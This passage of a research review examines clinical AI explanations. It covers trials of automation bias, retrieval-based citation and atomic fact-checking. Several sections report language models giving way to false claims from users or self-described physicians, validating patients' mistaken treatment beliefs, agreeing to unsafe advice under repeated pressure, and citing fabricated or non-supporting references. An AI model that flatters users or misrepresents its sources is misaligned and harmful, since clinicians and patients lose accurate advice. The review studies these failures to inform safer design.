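| A plausible but false physiological argument | 63.1% |
| Disagreement from a "Chief of Medicine" | 96.2% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their answers much less often. Still, the table suggests a problem with using "Are you sure?" as a test. The question would help a clinician only if the model changed its answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right, and this experiment challenged only correct answers.

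*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates in a much larger experiment, with 1.2 million trials across five open-weight models and 500 medical questions. The models adopted a false claim in 2.53% of trials when the user included it in the first message, and in 6.99% when the user made it after the model had answered correctly. After a correct answer, the odds of the model adopting the false claim were 2.62 times as high if the user claimed to be a physician as they were for a layperson.

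Citing several invented sources raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when the claim came first, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the claim followed a correct answer. The models' written reasoning suggests that they checked the sources more closely in the second case, though such reasoning may not show what drove the answer. Putting the correct answer in the model's instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

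Rates after a correct answer ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also judged all the responses, including its own, but its judgements agreed well with human ones in a sample of 480. Even this model can give way under longer pressure. In an example from *MedPRESS* (2026), a test in which a patient argues over five turns, the model gave safe advice for three turns about taking two acetaminophen products, then agreed to something unsafe.

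Models that read medical images may be more vulnerable. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, cites a benchmark in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave way to a user's wrong answer in 45.98% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59.15%. Some models built for medicine exceeded 95%, partly because they were poor at following instructions.

A tool-calling assistant has some protection against pressure from doctors, since the pneumonia model will return 8% regardless of the doctor's seniority. The language model that presents the number could still defer to the doctor, for instance by agreeing that the true risk is probably higher. A fixed template would prevent that, but it would also prevent the assistant from discussing a reasonable objection about asthma.

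### Echoing the user's opinion

A user can influence the answer without challenging it, as the hint tests on exam questions showed. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 14 models between March and September 2025. For each of 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative ones, such as laetrile, a simulated user sent five messages. The user asked about the evidence, cited a friend's experience, sought reassurance, thanked the model for its supposed recommendation and requested promotional text.

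The experiment varied whether the treatment was standard or alternative, whether the user favoured or opposed it, and whether the messages formed one conversation or reached the model separately. This produced 1,272 usable conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe if it scored below 6 out of 12 on their safety scale or contained a critical failure, such as endorsing something harmful.

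| Treatment | Unsafe when the user favoured it | Unsafe when the user opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| Standard | 8.7% | 13.4% |

Overall, 14.4% of conversations were unsafe when the user's view conflicted with the evidence and 5.1% when it agreed (odds ratio 3.14, 95% confidence interval 2.07 to 4.78). For standard treatments alone, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). GPT-5-mini scored the conversations more leniently than the human annotators did, so the true rates may be higher.

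Kouzy and colleagues attribute the gap to a tendency to affirm users' mistaken beliefs, but the last message suggests another possible explanation. Of the 111 conversations with a critical failure, 105 involved promotional text. Promoting laetrile as a cancer cure is dangerous in a way that promoting surgery is not, so a model that wrote whatever anyone requested would do worse in the first group even if it had no tendency to agree with users.

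Conversations in which the model could see the earlier messages were safer (5.2% unsafe) than separate messages (14.7%). This seems to conflict with the results from Ping and colleagues, but their simulated users contradicted a correct answer, while the simulated cancer patients followed a fixed script whatever the model wrote. Parts of the script, such as thanking the model for advice it had never given, also made little sense in isolation, which may have made the separate messages harder to answer safely.

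The user's tone can affect a chatbot's response even when no answer is clearly right. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* presented 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in four ways. The effects differed between the chatbots, and no version consistently brought their advice closer to that of a panel of specialists. When the patient was anxious about treatment, Claude hedged in 19.4% of cases instead of changing the treatment it recommended.

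### Understanding and reliance

The best evidence that dialogue helps healthcare workers comes from TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, most with no experience of machine learning. Each answered five questions about the diabetes model with TalkToModel and five with a conventional dashboard. They attempted 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right, compared with 74.7% and 66.1% for the dashboard. Overall, they answered about 79% of all questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. They also took about half as long with TalkToModel.

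The questions were about the model, for example whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular prediction. The study shows that conversation made it easier to get information out of the software, but it did not test whether that information improved decisions about patients.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, did study decisions, though with 306 laypeople and loan applications. Participants judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was 70% accurate. One group saw only the advice. The others could also consult SHAP, counterfactuals and three other kinds of explanation, through either a dashboard or a chat. When a participant initially disagreed with the model, one of the two had to be right, which made it possible to measure both sides of appropriate reliance:

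| What participants used | Kept their own correct decision | Switched to correct advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chat that addressed the participant's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Chat with a GPT-4 assistant | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every form of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct decision, and the GPT-4 assistant had a significantly stronger effect than the dashboard. Its users were also the worst at identifying which inputs most influenced the model's output. The tests showed no significant improvement in understanding over the dashboard, although the abstract says that conversation improved it. Differences in overall accuracy were not significant either.

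The GPT-4 assistant used tool calls to run the same explanation methods as the dashboard, then elaborated on the results in its own words. Connecting a chatbot to the real model therefore does not guarantee that people will use its advice well. He et al. suggest that fluent explanations gave participants an illusion of understanding. They added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the study, so that comparison is exploratory. Clinicians may also be harder to sway on medical questions than laypeople are on loan decisions.

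### Questions with checkable answers

Clinicians can often turn a question about the system's reasons into one about its behaviour, which they or the hospital's technical staff can check. With a language model, each check should use a new conversation and be repeated several times.

| Question | Can a rerun check the answer? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| What would the score be without asthma? | Yes | Remove asthma and run the model again |
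| Which single finding, if removed, would bring the score to 15% or more? | Yes | Remove each finding in turn |
| Would you still recommend home treatment without the referral letter? | Yes | Delete the letter and compare the recommendations |
| Why is the score 8%? | Only in part | Ask which changes would alter the score, then try them |
| Did the referral letter influence you? | Only in part | Delete the letter; a changed answer shows influence, but an unchanged one does not rule it out |
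| Why does the model treat asthma as protective? | No | Examine the training records |
| Are you sure? | No | Submit the original case again without the challenge, and check the advice against the patient's findings |

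## Explanations tied to sources

Source-linked explanations attach to each claim a document that the reader can open. This makes it easier for a clinician who doubts an answer to check it against published evidence instead of asking the system to justify it. The document may show that the claim is correct, but the model could still have produced the claim without using that document.

### Retrieval and citation

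The search step that puts passages in a language model's prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation. Software first cuts guidelines, textbooks or papers into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It converts the clinician's question in the same way and ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to it:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a passage. A value near 1 usually means that the two texts are about the same subject, though the passage may not answer the question.

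Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, added a check on whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. Their dermatology assistant, CORA, answers exam-style questions using 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. One language model plans the search, retrieves 50 candidate passages and checks whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it lists what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. Another program picks the ten best passages, and a second language model writes the answer. The second model is instructed to use only those passages and to list the ones it used.

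The search found enough evidence for only 2,207 of 4,855 questions (45.5%), and Chanda and colleagues compared models only on those questions. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest of five models, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but GPT-5 improved only from 92.7% to 93.0%. Both gained more on questions drawn from case reports published after their training ended (22.7 points for Gemma 3 and 3.4 for GPT-5). When a strong model answers standard questions, the main benefit of retrieval may therefore be that the reader can check the answer.

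### Why a citation does not show what produced the answer

GPT-5 could answer most of the exam questions without any passages, so when it cites a guideline, the guideline may have determined the answer or only matched what the model would have written anyway. The list of passages "used" doesn't show which happened, because the model generates that list as text, just as it generates its stated reasoning.

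Suppose the language model in the invented pneumonia case recommends treatment at home and cites a guideline passage saying that doctors can usually treat patients with a CURB-65 score of 0 or 1 at home. The patient's score is 1, so the passage supports the recommendation, but the model may have taken its advice from the referral letter. The citation justifies the advice without explaining how the model arrived at it.

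Deleting the passage and rerunning the model would be only a partial test, as it was for the letter. A more revealing test would be to replace the passage with one that recommends admission. If the model still recommended home treatment and cited the altered passage, the citation would be worthless.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, using 3,611 health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians. Overviews whose sources supported their statements well were no more accurate and complete than those whose sources did not (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without any sources scored 40.4% on the physicians' criteria, and overviews with sources scored 39.2%. The study does not show why. The software may write an answer first and then look for pages that match it, the model may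 rely on what it learned in training, or the pages may be poor.

### Atomic fact-checking

Some systems look for sources after writing the answer by design. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built one for cancer treatment. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that a reader can verify separately, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". The system works in five steps:

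1. GPT-4o writes an answer from seven retrieved guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, the software retrieves the seven most similar passages, and GPT-4o judges the fact true or false against them.
4. GPT-4o rewrites any false fact and checks it again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer to include the corrections.

Retrieving new passages for each fact worked better than reusing the original ones, but it means that a passage attached to an unchanged fact may not have been in the prompt when GPT-4o wrote that fact. If the check led to a correction, the retrieved passages did help produce the final text.

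On 40 real cases from a hospital's tumour board, where specialists plan cancer treatment together, fact-checking improved half the answers and made 7.5% worse. On 60 simpler test questions, it improved 10% and made none worse. False facts were uncommon, but the check caught only 46% of them in the tumour board cases and 47% in the test questions, so a tick beside a claim is weak evidence that it is correct. The link can also point to the wrong place. The passage the system ranked first was the right one 75% of the time, and the right one was in its top three 91.9% of the time.

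The fact-checking process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the initial answer, and it is not always the best way to improve accuracy. On a separate test of adherence to guidelines, it raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, but having the model criticise and revise its own answer raised the score to 28.3. Newer Gemini models did about equally well with either method, and some smaller models did better with fact-checking. For the larger models, the best reason to use fact-checking is that it gives the reader something to check.

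### Whether justification is enough

A doctor deciding on treatment mainly needs to know whether the advice is right for the patient. A guideline passage can help the doctor check this however the model works, just as a reference book can confirm a dose that a colleague remembers. It can also give the doctor a basis for reviewing the advice independently, which the FDA looks for. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) makes a related argument that people can trust a system because it demonstrably follows agreed standards, even if they don't find each decision intuitive. But that argument concerns explicit rules that software can check, and a list of references does not guarantee that a language model followed agreed standards in producing its advice.

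*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that clinicians need sufficient reason to believe a system is trustworthy, and that opacity undermines this. One well-supported answer gives them little reason to trust the next. In the invented case, the CURB-65 passage could justify home treatment. But if the model tends to copy referral letters, it may repeat a dangerous suggestion in a later case, and no number of good citations would reveal that tendency.

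Citations can also be selective. A search for passages similar to a claim may well find the general rule but miss an exception on the next page, such as one for patients with chronic lung disease. A guideline can also support the rule without showing that this patient meets its conditions. Vladika and colleagues partly address this by also checking facts about the patient against the question, but that check would not catch a false chart entry.

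Justification therefore seems sufficient for an individual treatment decision if the passage supports the whole claim, applies to the patient and is short enough for the doctor to read in time. It is not enough for investigating errors or predicting the system's behaviour. Even for treatment decisions, much depends on whether the citations support the claims and whether doctors notice when they don't.

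### How often citations support the claims

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict form of citation in which the model must copy a supporting quote word for word. The researchers gave 14 models relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked 222 questions written to be answerable from those guidelines. Software checked that each quote appeared in the source. A language model, whose judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators, decided whether the quote supported every detail of the claim. It then searched the rest of the supplied text for details the quotes had left out.

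| Model | Claims with an accurate quote | Claims that the quote fully supported | Claims that the quote or other supplied text fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

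Claude Opus 5 usually quoted accurately but too little. In one answer, it wrote that a woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote supported the dose and the purpose but not the starting time. Less often, a model turned "should" into "must" or applied advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them, but their quotes still did not support every point.

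Zhang and colleagues call this a near-best case, because the relevant evidence was always in the guidelines. They also stress that a fully supported claim may still be clinically wrong, for instance if the guideline is out of date. The 37.1% for Claude Opus 5 means that a doctor could not confirm the rest of its claims from the quotes alone, not that those claims were false.

Citations on the open web are less reliable. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the pages cited in the AI Overviews supported 56.7% of the cited statements the researchers could check (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice. Overviews on high-risk questions were the most likely to have no sources (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk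 questions). Many of the questions were longer than an ordinary search. For the shorter ones, missing sources were less common and less concentrated in high-risk topics.

A reference can be real but irrelevant, so a working link is not enough to verify it. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) checked the references that models gave for rare neuromuscular diseases when prompted to cite. Of 577 references from Claude Opus 4.6, 15.3% were clinically relevant, 78.9% were real papers on unrelated subjects and 5.9% did not exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's in neurocritical care were fabricated, many with plausible authors and journal titles.

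People who read the source can still disagree about whether a statement is accurate. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, three experts verified facts in summaries of cancer research. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Trials that measured trust and ratings

In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), Carl, Hetz and colleagues compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that includes references in its answers and shows previews of the source text. Thirty urologists assessed both on ten cancer cases in a randomised study. They rated UroBot's recommendations correct 73% of the time, against 50% for ChatGPT, and its sources verifiable 84% of the time, against 35%. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% did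 not exist or were outdated, and 83% gave no specific section.

UroBot had access to retrieved guidelines as well as a better display, so we cannot tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from better information and how much from showing it. The urologists judged the chatbots' recommendations, and the published results do not show whether the urologists' own decisions improved. The trial's ten cases also cover only a small part of urological cancer care.

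*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised trial in oncology, with 356 clinicians and 7,476 trust ratings. Breaking treatment recommendations into separate claims, each linked to a guideline, raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making the system transparent. Several of the researchers had helped develop the fact-checking method.

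The study measured clinicians' trust, not whether their decisions were correct. A rise of nearly 40 points would be welcome if it occurred mostly when the recommendations were right, but if trust rose just as much when they were wrong, clinicians would probably follow more bad advice too. This is a concern because the method missed more than half of the false facts in the tumour board cases.

### Physicians' decisions with CORA

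Chanda and colleagues did measure physicians' decisions. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, written by the open model Llama 4 Scout, with the passages it cited. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own. The researchers highlighted sentences relevant to the question and hid the sources' titles.

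With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. They were still less accurate than CORA alone, which was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), as calculated from the published counts.

The two rates that make up appropriate reliance depended strongly on whether the physician thought a citation supported the advice:

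| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician first wrong: adopted the advice | CORA wrong, physician first right: resisted the advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to give more weight to CORA's advice when it seemed supported. When either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 84% of the cases where the physician saw support and in 67% of the others. But when physicians saw support, they were only somewhat more likely to give up a wrong answer for CORA's right one (77%) than a right answer for CORA's wrong one (65%). The citations seem to have helped physicians decide when to defer, but to have done little to help them spot CORA's errors among the answers that seemed supported.

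The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the rate at which physicians resisted wrong advice is 17.2% to 52.6% when they thought the passage supported CORA's answer and 79.2% to 100% when they did not, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The physicians also judged support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers did not assign it at random. A physician who was already unsure might have found the answer persuasive and then read the passage more generously, in which case the doubt would explain both the rating and the change of mind.

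No group saw CORA's answers without citations, either. Overall, physicians resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, and they might have done no better without citations. Some of the changes of answer may have had little to do with the advice, since the published counts imply that six of the 23 abandoned right answers were on questions where CORA had agreed with the physician.

Chanda and colleagues reason that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, so physicians must have mistaken relevant sources for supporting ones. That is likely in most cases, though a guideline can also disagree with an exam's answer key. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports a similar effect for almost all other kinds of explanation, which change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

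Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether citations themselves cause the problem. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only share its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages at all. They also suggest that systems should warn when a search has found only weak evidence, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer.

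## How explanations change clinicians' and patients' decisions

A doctor who doubts CORA's advice can read the cited passage. A heat map or a paragraph of reasons usually gives the doctor nothing outside the system to check, so its value depends on what people do after seeing it. To measure that, researchers have to separate right advice from wrong advice, because overall accuracy combines the two:

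overall accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × W

Suppose a persuasive explanation raises users' accuracy from 85% to 90% when the AI's advice is right, but lowers it from 50% to 35% when the advice is wrong. If the advice is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 81.5% to 84.5%. If the advice is right only 60% of the time, overall accuracy falls from 71% to 68%.

### Early experiments on chest X-rays

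In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients described in short written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered this to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the predictions came with image explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI, roughly the role Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives them. An accompanying editorial warned that time pressure would probably make the errors worse.

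An explanation's design can also change decisions without the users noticing. In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University showed 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays each, along with simulated AI advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a box around the area on which the diagnosis was supposedly based, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own.

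| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the patient's X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The difference between the explanations was significant when the advice was right but not when it was wrong, though two wrong-advice cases per physician could easily have been too few to detect it. Both differences were small compared with the effect of the advice itself, since about three-quarters of diagnoses were wrong after wrong advice with either explanation. Physicians who saw boxes spent less time on the advice and aligned with it faster, whether or not it was right. The team suspects that the boxes encouraged physicians to rely on the advice without verifying it. The two groups' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly, so a survey would have missed the effect.

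### Step-by-step text for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared written formats. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in one of three formats:

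| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
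| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Step-by-step text also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 got 16 of 20 diagnoses right in the step-by-step format and 15 in the plain one. If radiologists get about 90% of cases right when the advice is right, that extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

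The researchers dealt with this in two ways, which gave different results. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step text as with the plain diagnosis (p = 0.016). Then they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, and the step-by-step text had no significant effect. Accuracy in these cases was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step text, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. Spitzer and colleagues point out that the second analysis drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It is still the more direct comparison of formats, and the list did best in it despite having looked like the weakest format.

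They attribute the benefit to radiologists being better able to spot errors in GPT-4's reasoning. Their figures support this only when step-by-step text is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice almost equally often with step-by-step text and with the plain diagnosis. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty step-by-step reasoning, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. Accepting those diagnoses was the right decision, but doing so no less often when the reasoning was faulty suggests that the radiologists were not using the steps as a check.

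The rate for the list may instead be high because five named options can look complete, so a radiologist may stop searching for a sixth. GPT-4 was also wrong about somewhat different cases in each format, and some of those cases may have been harder for anyone to diagnose.

### Skin photographs for laypeople and family doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a larger pair of experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence score. Some groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images, or a short written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images.

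| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns. The written explanation, which was the most persuasive, helped most when the AI was right and harmed most when it was wrong. Since the AI was usually right, the written explanation also had the best average, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If the effects stayed the same size, it would have a better average than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

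A developer could therefore truthfully report that written explanations improved accuracy, even though they made things worse for everyone who received wrong advice. Most of the overall gain came from people recognising harmless moles, which spares them worry and appointments. Wrongly dismissing a melanoma is more serious, because the person may lose the chance of early treatment.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph themselves. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by about 21 percentage points overall, with a gain of 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation.

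In MIT's account, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe writes that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) adds that the difference was not statistically significant, and the preprint reports p = 0.27. So the written explanations gave physicians no detectable gain in accuracy over the bare prediction, but the study does not show that they did harm. They did improve the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, which was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI.

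Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a firewall. But the physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they could lose at most 11.5 percentage points, while the laypeople started at about 70%. The physicians might have followed many wrong predictions in cases they would have got wrong anyway.

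A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task avoids some of this problem. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. But this measure also can't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician with an 11.5% chance of success on each photograph, who saw two or three wrong predictions and ignored them all, would still have about a 74% chance of being classed as deferential. The same flaw may partly explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

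Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. This difference amounts to three or four people, because the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either physicians or laypeople.

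### Better rationales for wrong suggestions

Improving the quality of an explanation could make some decisions worse if it makes people more likely to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital tested this in a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 and described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from a language model. Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71).

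One patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5. Three of five readers had started with a wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the right one.

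Whether readers gain from better rationales depends on how often the model is right. If readers normally reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 40% of incorrect ones, applying the two odds ratios once would change these figures to about 16% and 53%. In the study, GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right in 76% of cases. Out of 100 such suggestions, readers would accept about three more correct ones and three more incorrect ones. GPT-4o, working from the images, was right in only 27% of cases, so readers would accept about one more correct suggestion and ten more incorrect ones per 100. AuntMinnie attributes the higher accuracy to the written descriptions, but the two set-ups also used different models.

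Clinicians also do not reliably catch AI errors when they judge a rationale. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' trust in AI reasoning with the accuracy of the output. With a reasoning model that did not use tools, physicians trusted an incorrect output in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37. They made significantly fewer such errors with a model that used tools. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the suggested diagnoses, although the explanations contained a non-trivial number of errors.

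Specialists can still benefit from explanations that refer to features they know. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a mean balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain does not show what happened when the AI was wrong. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses.

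### Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 measured more directly how much wrong advice worsens diagnoses, without varying the explanations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

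| | Recommendations without inserted errors | Errors in three of six recommendations | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect them.

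The averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they include three cases where the advice had no inserted error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the physicians with faulty advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct about 37 percentage points less often. Every physician had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

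### Remedies

**Warnings about the answer.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this kind of error in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. As a nudge, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the group without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

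This result is promising, but the nudge gave physicians a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful, because a red light meant that other models had flagged that particular recommendation as doubtful. The nudge may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect these more easily than the mistakes that language models make naturally and tend to share. A shared mistake would get a green light. The overall score also doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from accepting right advice.

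**Reliability on similar cases.** A system could instead report how well it has done on cases like the current one. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to predict where another model would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and the screen showed the model's accuracy for the relevant group. The study recruited 272 American adults online to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. One group of participants worked alone, and four saw predictions that were right 80% of the time. Those four saw the predictions either by themselves or with one addition: the model's overall accuracy, a confidence score or the model's accuracy for similar people.

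*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by some of the same researchers, applies results from what appears to be the same experiment to medicine. It reports that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while stating its accuracy on similar cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Participants' decisions improved even though they did not report understanding the system any better. The 2025 paper, however, concluded that any information about performance improved results. Both papers found that information about similar cases helps, so that finding is better supported than the claim that stating overall accuracy does not. Neither result comes from clinicians or patients.

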